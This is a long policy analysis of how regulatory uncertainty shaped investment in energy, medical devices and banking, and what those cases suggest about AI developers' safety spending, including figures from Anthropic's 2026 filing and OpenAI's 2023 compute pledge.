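Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier reformed their electricity markets and then reversed the reforms. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examines whether those reversals made companies respond less to the renewable requirements.

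According to Dorsey's summary of her work, the requirements increased investment in renewable power on average, but by significantly less in states with a history of reversing policies. This supports the argument that a government's record affects how companies respond to its next promise, even one about a different policy.

Dorsey points out that a state's history of reversing reforms is only an indirect measure of what investors believe. States that reversed their reforms may also have had less wind, slower permitting or weaker requirements. As with the scrubbers, a company that expects a repeal expects a more lenient rule as well as an uncertain one.

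Holburn (2012) compares Texas and Ontario, which both committed early to renewable power. Texas adopted a policy in 1999 that led to a target of 5,880 megawatts of capacity by 2015, and the state had far exceeded it by 2010. Ontario announced in 2003 that it wanted 2,700 megawatts by 2010 but reached barely half of that. Holburn considers Ontario's higher regulatory risk one reason for the difference, but acknowledges that economic, social and environmental differences may also have contributed. Two cases are too few to show how much of the gap regulatory risk explains.

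Research on new technology shows the same pattern. *The impact of policy and uncertainty on innovation in the wind industry* finds that European countries with stronger policy commitments produced more innovation in wind power, but the benefit was smaller where policy was more uncertain. A safety law might therefore lead to less safety research than its text implies if developers expect the next legislature to repeal it. New York's quick rewrite of its AI law and the EU's late postponement give developers some reason to expect changes, although neither government abandoned its law.

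### How soon the decision comes

*Investment Risks under Uncertain Climate Change Policy* (Blyth et al., 2007) used a real-options model of power companies and found that a policy decision poses more risk to investment as it gets closer. The paper concluded that governments could reduce this risk by setting climate policy for longer periods.

To see why, suppose a company can build a power plant for $100 million and could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere. When the government settles its climate policy, the plant's yearly earnings will permanently rise or fall by $5 million, with equal probability. If the policy were already settled, the company would build a plant that earned $10 million a year. The table shows how much the plant must earn on average for the company to build now rather than wait for the decision.

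| Years until the decision | Yearly earnings needed to build now ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 11.2 |

A distant policy decision matters less because a company that waited for it would lose the money the plant could earn in the meantime. Earnings far in the future are also worth less today.

This reasoning applies to a new AI model, which can earn back much of its cost before a distant law takes effect, but not to an audit system that has no use until then. The developer loses no revenue by postponing the audit system, so delaying the policy decision gives it no reason to start building. Longer policy periods encourage rule-specific safety investment only once the rule exists, because the developer then has more years to use the system.

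### Companies that did not wait

In *Regulatory Uncertainty: A Reason to Postpone Investments? Not Necessarily*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), by contrast, found European power companies that invested even though the future rules of the EU's emissions trading system were unclear. They identified three motives: to secure resources that would help the companies compete, to use resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from politicians and the public.

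Case studies can show why a company invested, but not how much more it would have invested under settled rules. The first two motives apply more naturally to AI capabilities than to compliance. A developer may buy scarce chips before its rivals do, or train a new model because it already has the staff and the data centre. A developer that wants to relieve outside pressure could do safety work sooner, especially work the public can see.

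Some American coal companies postponed controls on conventional pollutants until Congress had settled its position on climate change, according to *The Dirty Climate Debate*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*. Others went ahead and met opposition from environmental groups, which feared that the companies would use the expensive new equipment to justify running old plants for longer. The essay concludes that the uncertainty slowed the installation of controls overall.

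In this case, uncertainty about climate law delayed work that was useful under another rule. A scrubber is worth buying only if the plant stays open, and a strict climate law might have closed it. An AI developer could have the same reason to postpone safeguards for a product that a future law might ban.

### Separating uncertainty from stricter policy

Studies of a single rule cannot easily separate the effects of uncertainty about the rule from the effects of its expected strictness. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, using 35 years of American climate policy.

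The researchers began with a newspaper index like the economy-wide indexes, but limited to climate policy. It covers 7.87 million articles in the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and *Los Angeles Times*, and counts those that discuss climate policy and use some form of the word "uncertain". Its correlation with the general index by Baker and colleagues is only 0.36, so it measures something fairly distinct.

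Such an index can still rise when the economy changes or a strict law is about to pass. The researchers therefore identified 146 events between 1985 and 2019 that had mainly political, ideological or climate-related causes. For each event, they measured how much newspaper coverage of climate policy increased on that day and the next, compared with the two days before. They classified the event as a tightening of policy, a loosening or neither, and removed the part of the increase that this classification explained. They treated what remained as the change in uncertainty.

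Decisions that weaken climate policy can either reduce uncertainty or increase it. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended President Obama's plan to limit emissions from power plants, which reduced uncertainty about the near future. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which increased uncertainty about the country's long-term commitments.

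The table shows the estimated effects of a 50% rise in uncertainty, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle. Most of the declines were largest after about two years.

| | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | −0.5% |
| Industrial production | −0.7% |
| Private investment | About −2% |
| Unemployment rate | +0.2 percentage points |
| Commodity prices | +2.9% |
| Average investment by listed companies | −2% |
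| Average R&D spending by listed companies | −1.6% |

When the researchers skipped the step that removed the direction of policy, the estimated effects on industrial production and unemployment were noticeably smaller. Mixing strictness with uncertainty can therefore hide part of the harm from uncertainty. Government investment barely changed, which also fits their interpretation, because a real change in climate policy would probably have changed public spending.

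Uncertainty also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but only by reducing economic activity. Emissions fell about as much as output did, so emissions per dollar of output did not fall and may have risen slightly.

The company data cover 11,871 listed firms from 1986 to 2019. The measure of a company's exposure is how often its managers discussed climate change in calls with investors. When a company's exposure was one standard deviation above its own average, it cut investment by a further 0.8% and R&D by a further 0.3%. Because each company is compared with itself at other times, permanent differences between companies can't explain these cuts. After three years, though, the more exposed companies were spending more on R&D, perhaps to adapt.

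Mining, oil and gas companies and utilities, by contrast, increased their investment, at least in the short term, while cutting R&D particularly sharply. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that these companies may have hurried to complete polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it rushed to train a large model while cutting its safety research.

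The data cannot confirm that explanation because they do not separate spending on a new gas field from spending on a wind farm or a scrubber, and utilities build all kinds of plants. Companies would have reason to rush only if they expected stricter rules, and more reason if those rules exempted existing projects. So even if the explanation is right, companies may have rushed because they expected stricter rules, an effect the method may not have fully separated from that of uncertainty.

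The main estimates have a similar weakness. The basic classification records only whether an event tightened or loosened policy, so a minor regulation counts the same as a major law. Allowing for the size of the change gave similar results. But the method still relies on newspaper coverage reflecting uncertainty, and not just how interesting an event was, after accounting for the direction of policy.

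### Uncertainty about stronger and weaker policy

Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, built a main index of American climate-policy uncertainty and separate indices for uncertainty about stronger policy and uncertainty about weaker policy.

An earlier version, *Climate policy uncertainty and firms' and investors' behavior* (Basaglia, Carattini and colleagues, 2022), explains how they did this. They searched three national newspapers for articles that combined terms for climate, policy and uncertainty. They also ran separate searches that added words associated with either progress or failure. They raised the share of relevant articles above 80% by reading several hundred articles and adjusting the search terms.

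To isolate the effect on companies, they compared industries that emit different amounts of carbon dioxide. Makers of cookies and crackers emit about 0.6 tons for every million dollars of revenue, while cement makers emit about 3,310. If climate-policy uncertainty matters, cement companies should react to it more strongly than cookie companies in the same month. This comparison could still mislead if a recession hurt the more exposed companies harder, as could Baker and colleagues' comparison of government suppliers.

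The 2025 version finds that uncertainty led companies in carbon-intensive industries to cut capital spending, employment and R&D. They also filed fewer patents, particularly for clean technologies. This effect was separate from the effects of actual policy changes and general economic uncertainty.

The fall in clean patents is the closest parallel here to a fall in safety research. Clean technology, like much safety work, earns more if governments adopt strict rules, so its developers may suffer more from uncertainty than companies whose products sell without those rules. But patent counts miss useful research that companies don't patent.

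The two research teams agree more about R&D than about capital spending. Basaglia and colleagues found that carbon-intensive companies cut both, whereas Gavriilidis and colleagues found that investment rose among oil, gas, mining and utility companies. Part of the difference may come from how they grouped companies, since Basaglia's carbon-intensive industries also include manufacturers such as cement makers. Berestycki, Carattini and colleagues extended the newspaper method to 12 countries for the OECD in *Measuring and Assessing the Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2022), and also found lower investment among polluting and capital-intensive companies.

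In the 2022 version, the effects of uncertainty depended heavily on whether policy seemed to be getting stricter or weaker. Uncertainty reduced R&D, employment and share prices overall, but could have positive effects when it came from setbacks to climate policy. Doubt about whether a strict law will survive is partly good news for a polluting company. Companies reacted more when the news pointed towards stricter rules.

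In the worked example, a move in the chance of the strict AI rule from 50% to either 75% or 25% would reduce the developer's uncertainty by the same amount. But the chance that it would eventually do the safety project would rise to 75% in the first case and fall to 25% in the second. The separate indices therefore show that direction matters, but they do not measure uncertainty with expected strictness held constant.

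Companies can even invest sooner if they expect a policy to become less generous. Many governments have guaranteed the price of renewable electricity to encourage investment. In a model of such guarantees, *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* finds that companies invest earlier when a cut to the guaranteed price becomes more likely or when the expected cut is larger. As with the temporary safety subsidy described earlier, companies have a reason to invest before the terms get worse.

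Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023) used weather to isolate the effect of uncertainty about green subsidies in China. They found that changes in the weather altered air pollution, which altered how much local governments spent on the subsidies. Companies in cities where this made subsidies less predictable spent less on green R&D, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer researchers. Because companies do not control the weather, this design avoids the problem that a weak economy might cause both uncertainty and low investment. The results would still be misleading if bad air affected research in some other way, for instance by driving scientists out of a city.

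### Where the comparison with AI fails

Energy technology changes slowly. A scrubber designed in 2005 could still remove sulphur dioxide many years later, so one installed early kept most of its value. AI safety tests go out of date much faster, which gives developers another reason to postpone rule-specific work. A three-year delay also matters more for AI than for a power plant that runs for 40 years, because several generations of models might appear without the safeguards in that time. Even if AI developers delayed by less than power companies did, the delay could do more harm.

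Pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. Instruments at American coal plants record sulphur dioxide emissions, and the EPA publishes the hourly data. A power company can use these measurements to calculate how many permits a scrubber would save, and Dorsey could check whether plants had become cleaner. Without comparable measurements of AI risk, it would be harder for developers to estimate the value of early safety work and for researchers to tell whether uncertainty had reduced that work.

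Rules can change even when regulators have good measurements. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop considering lives saved when setting air pollution rules, according to Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty*. The agency can measure the pollution as precisely as before, but companies now have to guess how it will weigh the harm.

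Many power companies can pass the cost of pollution controls on to their customers. In Dorsey's 2017 data, 77% of coal-burning units were under a system in which regulators set electricity prices to cover the owner's approved costs. If regulators approve a scrubber, the owner recovers its money even if the pollution rule later disappears. AI developers have no such protection, so they lose more money on a wasted safety project and may have a stronger reason to wait than these power companies had.

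*Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) finds that American companies with limited access to finance were less likely to invest in pollution controls and more likely to release toxic pollutants. The difference was larger when environmental policy was uncertain, for example around close elections for governor. Smaller AI developers might therefore delay safety work more than Google would.

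Regulated power companies also face less competition than AI developers. A utility with a local monopoly loses almost no business to rivals while it waits for a court to rule. AI developers likewise lose little to rivals by delaying compliance work, but they could lose more by delaying a stronger model. The energy studies are therefore better evidence about how uncertain rules affect compliance work than about whether such rules would delay a stronger model.

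## What drug makers, device makers and banks did when rules were unsettled

Medicine offers evidence on what happens when a rule stops a company from selling a product until it has done the safety work. The maker of an artificial heart valve must test the valve and have a regulator accept the results before selling it, whereas a coal plant's owner could postpone installing a scrubber to control pollution and still sell electricity. Banking offers evidence on the timing of rules, because international regulators told banks years in advance how much more capital they would need.

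### Approval before sale

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is safe and effective before they sell it. Around 10% of devices are in this group, according to ISPOR's *Regulatory Pathway and Market Approval Process*. Makers of new drugs face the same basic requirement.

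Suppose a company has designed a heart valve that would earn $200 million, and a clinical trial would cost $40 million. If the company could sell the valve untested, it would pay for the trial only if good results were worth at least $40 million in extra sales or avoided lawsuits. If it needs approval to sell the valve, it earns nothing unless the trial leads to approval. It would run the trial even if it thought the valve had only a 25% chance of approval, because the expected revenue of $50 million exceeds the cost.

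The same link can stop both the product and the testing. If the company had not yet designed the valve and the design would cost $60 million, the whole project would cost $100 million and would need at least a 50% chance of approval to be worthwhile. A company that put the chance at 40% would neither design the valve nor test it. Requiring approval before sale prevents a company from selling first and testing later, but it also means that doubts about the regulator can discourage product development as well as safety work.

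Testing before sale also delays useful products. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, where testing requirements are looser. It finds signs that doctors and patients learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. In its model, American policy is close to the best for companies and patients combined, while the EU could gain from more testing. The paper examines how strict rules should be and doesn't address the effect of uncertainty about them. Its findings support mandatory tests only where the tests reveal how good a product is.

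### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

A company may know that it needs approval without knowing what evidence the regulator will accept. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the FDA's approval process than the devices that followed it, or about 28 months compared with 21. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that applied early.

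Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay also uses up 16–21% of the time the first company can expect to have the market to itself. This implies that the company can expect about three to four years without competitors.

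*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), an earlier summary covering device approvals from 1977 to 2007, attributes much more of the delay in approval to uncertainty about procedure than to a device's technical novelty, which had little to do with it. The FDA did not know how to judge the results of different kinds of study, and companies did not know which data to collect.

FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that some implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, faced approval delays even though the FDA had been evaluating defibrillators for years. The agency approved the first one in 1983. The delayed devices were modified versions that received a new product code from 1998 onward, which made them the first of a new type.

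After the FDA issued formal guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The reduction was 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, and 2.8 months for heart valves. The FDA might have become faster without the guidance as it gained experience, but the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone is not enough to shorten approval times.

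Stern also found that the share of companies short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers, the first companies to make a new type of device, than among followers. Small companies made up 7–17% of pioneers in devices but 36–55% in drugs, so small size alone does not stop a company from going first. But the two industries differ in many other ways, and a new type of device may cost more to develop. The evidence that unclear procedures slow approval is stronger than the evidence that they deter small companies.

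These results complicate the argument that an AI developer should act early to shape a standard. The first company to make a new kind of device waits while the regulator works out how to judge it, and its rivals then benefit from the guidance. A developer that submitted the first of a new kind of safety audit might have the same experience, unless the regulator adopted a format that its rivals found hard to match.

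### Which companies hold back

Unclear rules can slow the step from research to products more than the research itself. In 2007 the FDA published a report on how it would regulate nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to diagnose or treat disease. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* finds that the resulting uncertainty slowed the work of turning research into technical applications, particularly for emerging topics, and links the slowdown to reduced business activity. The FDA's report may also have led companies to expect stricter review, which would have slowed this work too.

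Where companies can sell without approval, the most careful may hold back first. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of views on digital health, some participants argued that drug companies' caution leaves more of digital health to start-ups with weaker internal checks. The head of one start-up did not know which class of medical device to choose, and other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes. Participants also thought that many companies launch products without contacting a regulator first.

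These are opinions and do not measure how often this happens, but they point to a danger that averages would miss. If unclear rules led cautious AI developers to delay releases while careless ones went ahead, the public could end up using less safe systems even if no developer had cut its safety spending.

A detailed rule can still leave a company unsure how long approval will take. The EU tightened its device rules, and the typical path from application to certificate now takes about 19–22 months, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper. A substantial share of that time passes before the technical assessment starts or after it ends. These figures come from a voluntary industry survey. Better data should be available from January 2028, when the organisations that certify devices must publish their median times. An AI approval rule would need enough assessors as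 well as clear wording.

### Promising to buy a vaccine before it exists

Approval rules penalize a company that skips testing, but they don't make it profitable to develop a product whose customers cannot pay. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidize a future vaccine for poor countries if it meets technical standards and the maker keeps its price low. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that this protects vaccine makers from hold-up, because governments would otherwise press for a lower price once a company had paid for the research and the factory.

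In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The scheme started in 2009 under GAVI, an international vaccine alliance. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. An estimated 200 million doses were needed each year, and each company's share of the fund depended on how many of them it agreed to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year would receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales.

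The donors tied the money to capacity because, with only a fixed subsidy per dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected the whole fund. A larger factory would have brought in the money sooner but not increased the total.

In the first round in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, and they later increased their commitments. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and yearly supply exceeded 160 million doses. The vaccines have saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Purchasers and the public still pressed for lower prices during the contracts, and the price fell to $2.90.

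None of this proves that the promise caused the investment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, write that "we lack a valid counterfactual". Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made the promise, so the companies had done much of the research without it. The promise could more plausibly have affected how much factory capacity they built.

The best available comparison is with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. GAVI supported purchases of that vaccine over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and its shortages were less severe. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The commitment probably helped, but two vaccines can spread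 at different speeds for many reasons.

Kremer and colleagues also considered whether the donors should have offered $2 a dose instead of $3.50. They assumed the donors could spend the savings on programmes that bought a year of healthy life for $1,638. The lower price would have been better only if the chance of companies refusing it was below 1.5%. If the alternative programmes cost just $150 per healthy year, the donors could have accepted a 25% chance of refusal. Overpaying somewhat is therefore a smaller mistake than offering too little to attract companies, provided the product is worth far more than it costs.

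A government could make a similar promise for AI safety, for instance to pay for a method that reliably detects deception by AI models. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) conclude in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best terms for such promises differ greatly between early research and a nearly finished product. For a nearly finished method, the government could pay for capacity, such as a set number of model evaluations a year. For early research, it would have to define success in advance, and companies with a method to sell would lobby for a definition that suited them.

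### Mortgage lending without a limit

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required American lenders to make sure that borrowers could repay their mortgages. Lenders would get legal protection for "qualified" mortgages. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed criteria for these, including the share of a borrower's monthly income that went to debt payments, but it did not say how high that share could be. Lenders guessed that the limit would be between 36% and 43%. They learned in January 2013 that it was 43%.

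In October 2012, the head of Wells Fargo's mortgage business complained that lenders did not know the exact definitions in unsettled mortgage rules, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry Future Hasn’t Come Into Focus Over The Past Year* (2012). That month, the presidential candidate Mitt Romney said banks were reluctant to lend because "qualified mortgage" (QM) had not been defined. Credit Slips' *Is QM What’s Holding Back the Housing Market?* (2012) accepted that the uncertainty probably had some effect but called his claim "misleadingly selective".

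Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), in *Lending on hold*, tested the claim bank by bank, using more than 2,500 letters that banks and credit unions sent to regulators about the proposal. A bank's uncertainty score is the share of words in its letter that express uncertainty or are negative, and banks that sent no letter scored zero. Gissler and colleagues' 2015 working paper describes the method in detail.

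Banks that were more uncertain shifted towards borrowers with little debt. When a bank's uncertainty score was one standard deviation above average, its loans to borrowers in the doubtful range of 37–43% fell by 31% relative to its loans to borrowers below 21%. Among banks that had written letters, the fall was 20%. An AI developer might similarly move from products near a possible legal limit to those that almost any rule would allow.

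The more uncertain banks also made fewer loans in total, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which banks the researchers compared. The table shows how much the monthly number of new loans fell, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of extra uncertainty.

| Borrower's debt payments as a share of income | All banks | Only banks that wrote letters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 21% | 1.07 | 0.19 |
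| 21–28% | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| 29–36% | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 37–43% | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| 44–50% | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The estimates in the last column are more believable, because the banks that wrote letters were mostly large and the comparison of all banks therefore partly contrasts large banks with small ones. These smaller estimates are modest, and they are no larger for borrowers in the range where the limit was in doubt than for those who would have qualified under any expected limit. The missing number can't fully explain that pattern. Banks may have worried more about whether the legal protection would hold up in court, the subject that appeared most often near words of uncertainty in their letters.

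The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the rule by using old lawsuits. Banks that had faced more lawsuits under the same lending law before 2004 sounded more uncertain and cut lending more. But these banks also had more to lose if the final protection was weak. Negative words in a letter could also mean that a bank expected a strict rule, rather than that it was uncertain. And the final rule resolved the uncertainty in the banks' favor, with a limit at the lenient end of the expected range and strong legal protection.

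The published article makes a weaker claim than the working paper. It describes a correlation and offers "suggestive evidence" that banks uncertain about the rule reduced lending more. Total lending grew for most types of borrower while the rule was unsettled, so the uncertainty seems to have slowed some banks' lending without stopping it.

### Banks that met the Basel III rules early

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an international group of regulators whose standards each country writes into its own law. In response to the same crisis, it issued the Basel III standards, with start dates spread over several years. The central requirement is that a bank have core capital equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. Core capital is mainly money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted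 assets therefore needs at least $7 billion of it, and the largest banks need more.

Banks adjusted to the Basel III rules before the deadlines. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) dates each rule's effect from the day a country proposed it, because banks typically adjust then instead of waiting for the final rule. Average core capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. The largest global banks collectively met their capital requirements five years early, according to GlobalCapital's *Fitch sees banks hit Basel III ratios early*.

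A general rise in ratios could have other causes, since investors also wanted safer banks after the crisis. The Committee therefore checked whether banks that started with lower ratios improved faster than the rest. The table shows how much more a bank's ratio had improved after five years for each percentage point lower it started.

| Requirement | When it took effect | Extra improvement by weaker banks (percentage points) |
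|---|---|---|
| Core capital | Broadly by the end of 2013, with buffers phased in later | 0.18 |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | 2015 in most countries | 0.42 |
| Capital relative to all assets, without risk weights | 2018, with disclosure from 2015 | No clear effect |
| Stable funding over a year | After 2019 in most countries | No clear effect |

A year after the proposals, weaker banks had begun to catch up on core capital and liquid assets. They had not caught up on the two requirements with later dates, although average ratios improved for those too. This fits the idea that companies respond sooner to nearer deadlines. But the 2018 requirement was a backstop that constrained only a minority of banks, so many had little reason to respond.

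Weak capital ratios also tend to move back towards the average without any new rule. A comparison within Japan helps to answer this objection, because internationally active banks, which had to follow Basel III, raised their core capital ratios more than banks that did not have to.

Banks met the requirements mostly by adding capital rather than by shrinking. The Committee found no robust evidence that weaker banks' lending grew more slowly, but it did find that their borrowing and shareholder funding became cheaper, so investors were rewarding them for becoming safer. An AI developer would have a similar reason to act early only if its investors or customers could see that its systems had become safer and cared about that.

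Capital also differs from most safety spending because a bank that raises it still has it. If the rule had changed, a bank could have returned the extra money to shareholders or lent more. The theory of waiting applies mainly to spending that a company can't recover, so banks' early response to Basel III is weak evidence of whether AI developers would build an expensive audit system before they had to.

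### What happened when the later dates slipped

The Committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III in December 2017, which changed how banks measure risk and limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement. The rules were originally due to start in January 2022 and apply in full by 2027, according to A-Team Insight. The Committee then moved both dates back a year.

The delay had little effect on how much capital banks held. Their shortfalls had already fallen by almost 75% between the end of 2015 and mid-2018. At the end of 2021, before the new start date, the largest banks were only €0.1 billion short in total, according to Finadium's *Basel III capital ratios for largest global banks at highest level*. BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* reports no shortfall at any bank in its sample. But most banks had enough capital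 before the delay, so the delay can't show how they would have responded if the deadline had been unreliable from the start.

Countries have since moved further apart. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 seminar, describes the range:

- Japan's large banks have applied the rules in full since March 2024.
- Britain plans to start in January 2027, two years late.
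- The EU has twice delayed its rules for banks' trading activities.
- The United States has recently published a new proposal.

An industry speaker complained that banks in countries that applied the rules on time were at a disadvantage. A regulator replied, in effect, that large international banks had often lobbied for the differences between countries. A company that expects foreign rivals to get more time has a reason to lobby for a delay at home, and each delay strengthens the next company's case. The same could happen with AI rules if one country required costly testing while others postponed it.

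Britain will let banks keep their existing models of market risk until January 2028, in case it decides to align its rules with the American ones. If a new model costs $50 million and there is an even chance that the American rules will require a bank to rebuild it, building now would cost $75 million on average, compared with $50 million for waiting. Waiting saves money on work that depends on the exact rule, but capital is useful under any version. The seminar included no measurements of how much work banks had postponed, so the effect of the delays on this kind of spending remains uncertain.

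### The tests that AI does not have

In both industries, rules affected which projects companies chose as well as how much they spent. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* points to a similar change under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, when companies moved from radical to incremental innovation. If AI models needed approval, a developer might release small improvements to an approved model and delay a new one that the regulator had no settled way to judge.

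The comparison with both industries is limited because AI lacks agreed safety tests. A clinical trial can measure how many patients recover and how many have side effects, and a regulator can calculate a bank's capital from its accounts. An evaluator can check whether an AI model helps with hacking, but no accepted test shows that a model will not deceive its users in situations the evaluator did not try. An approval rule for AI would therefore put almost every new model in the position of the first device of its kind. If approval took about 28 months, as it did for those devices, the model would be out of date before anyone could buy it. Regulators would also have to keep revising their guidance as tests went out of date, and each revision would make developers less sure which evidence to collect.

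Medical testing also works partly because a product usually harms the people who use it, so a trial with a few hundred patients can reveal the harm. Some of the worst AI risks, such as a large cyberattack, would harm people who never used the model, so a trial with willing customers might go well and still reveal little about those risks.

A bank that is $2 billion short of its capital requirement can retain profits or sell shares until it has enough. An AI developer can't be sure that spending $2 billion on research will make a model safe, so it may miss a published deadline even if it starts early. A Basel-style timetable would therefore suit requirements that developers already know how to meet, such as protecting model weights or reporting incidents, better than a required level of safety that nobody can yet measure.

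## What AI companies have done while the rules were unsettled

AI companies greatly increased their spending on capabilities while the rules were unsettled, and government intervention sometimes changed when they released a model. It is much harder to tell whether they have spent less on safety than they would have under settled rules, because they do not have to report their safety spending the way American coal plants report their emissions and banks report their capital.

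### Anthropic's accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before first selling shares to the public in the United States. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
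| Compute and infrastructure expense | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute expense per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |

Anthropic's compute expense grew 3.8-fold in a year when the rules were changing constantly. Its revenue grew 14-fold, so demand for its products alone could explain the extra spending.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more, with compute commitments of roughly $800 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company waiting for the rules to settle would be unlikely to promise so much. The commitments may also be hard to reverse, since Anthropic warns investors that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

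Most of Anthropic's compute does not serve paying customers. Gan calculates from the filing that serving them accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Some of that was safety work, but the accounts do not show how much, because Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

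*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes ways to track AI development and includes estimates of how the company uses its own research and development compute. Safety work used about 6% of that compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI systems used about 12%. Gan notes that the safety figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

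If that week was typical and the whole 73% went to research, safety work used about $390 million of compute in the first half of 2026. The figure would be lower if serving free users used much of the 73%. The estimate leaves out salaries, which matter more than chips for some kinds of safety work.

One week's figure cannot show whether safety work was growing or shrinking. If safety's share of all compute had fallen from 12% a year earlier to 6%, Anthropic would still be spending almost twice as much on compute for safety, because its total compute expense grew 3.8-fold. A critic could then accurately report a decline by citing the share, while the company could accurately report growth by citing the spending.

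### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the compute it had secured so far for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, spread over four years. The amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000, the pledge would have covered 20 units, or 2% of the larger total.

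OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had been struggling to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

Uncertainty about AI rules does not explain this well. The research was general safety work that would be useful under almost any law, and OpenAI had other uses for the same chips. The pledge is better evidence that companies can be time-inconsistent too. OpenAI gained from announcing the pledge in 2023 but had a reason to abandon it once compute became scarce. No outsider could enforce it.

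Most other published figures cover research as a whole. Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share was about 60% in 2025. These shares all include some safety work. A group of prominent scientists has asked companies to devote at least a third of their research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of compute rather than of a research budget, so the two are only roughly comparable.

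### What changed after each legal event

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, probably changed little at Anthropic. The company endorsed the bill in 2025, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Anthropic had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Lansing (2026) considers much stronger in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. A law that requires what companies already do reduces uncertainty but adds little safety work.

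President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made it less certain that those laws would last, but there is no sign that it slowed investment in capabilities. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's compute expense was $5.56 billion, four times the $1.39 billion of a year earlier. Developers do not publish what they spend on preparing for state audits, so it is unknown whether the order led any of them to postpone that work.

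In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy, the president said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

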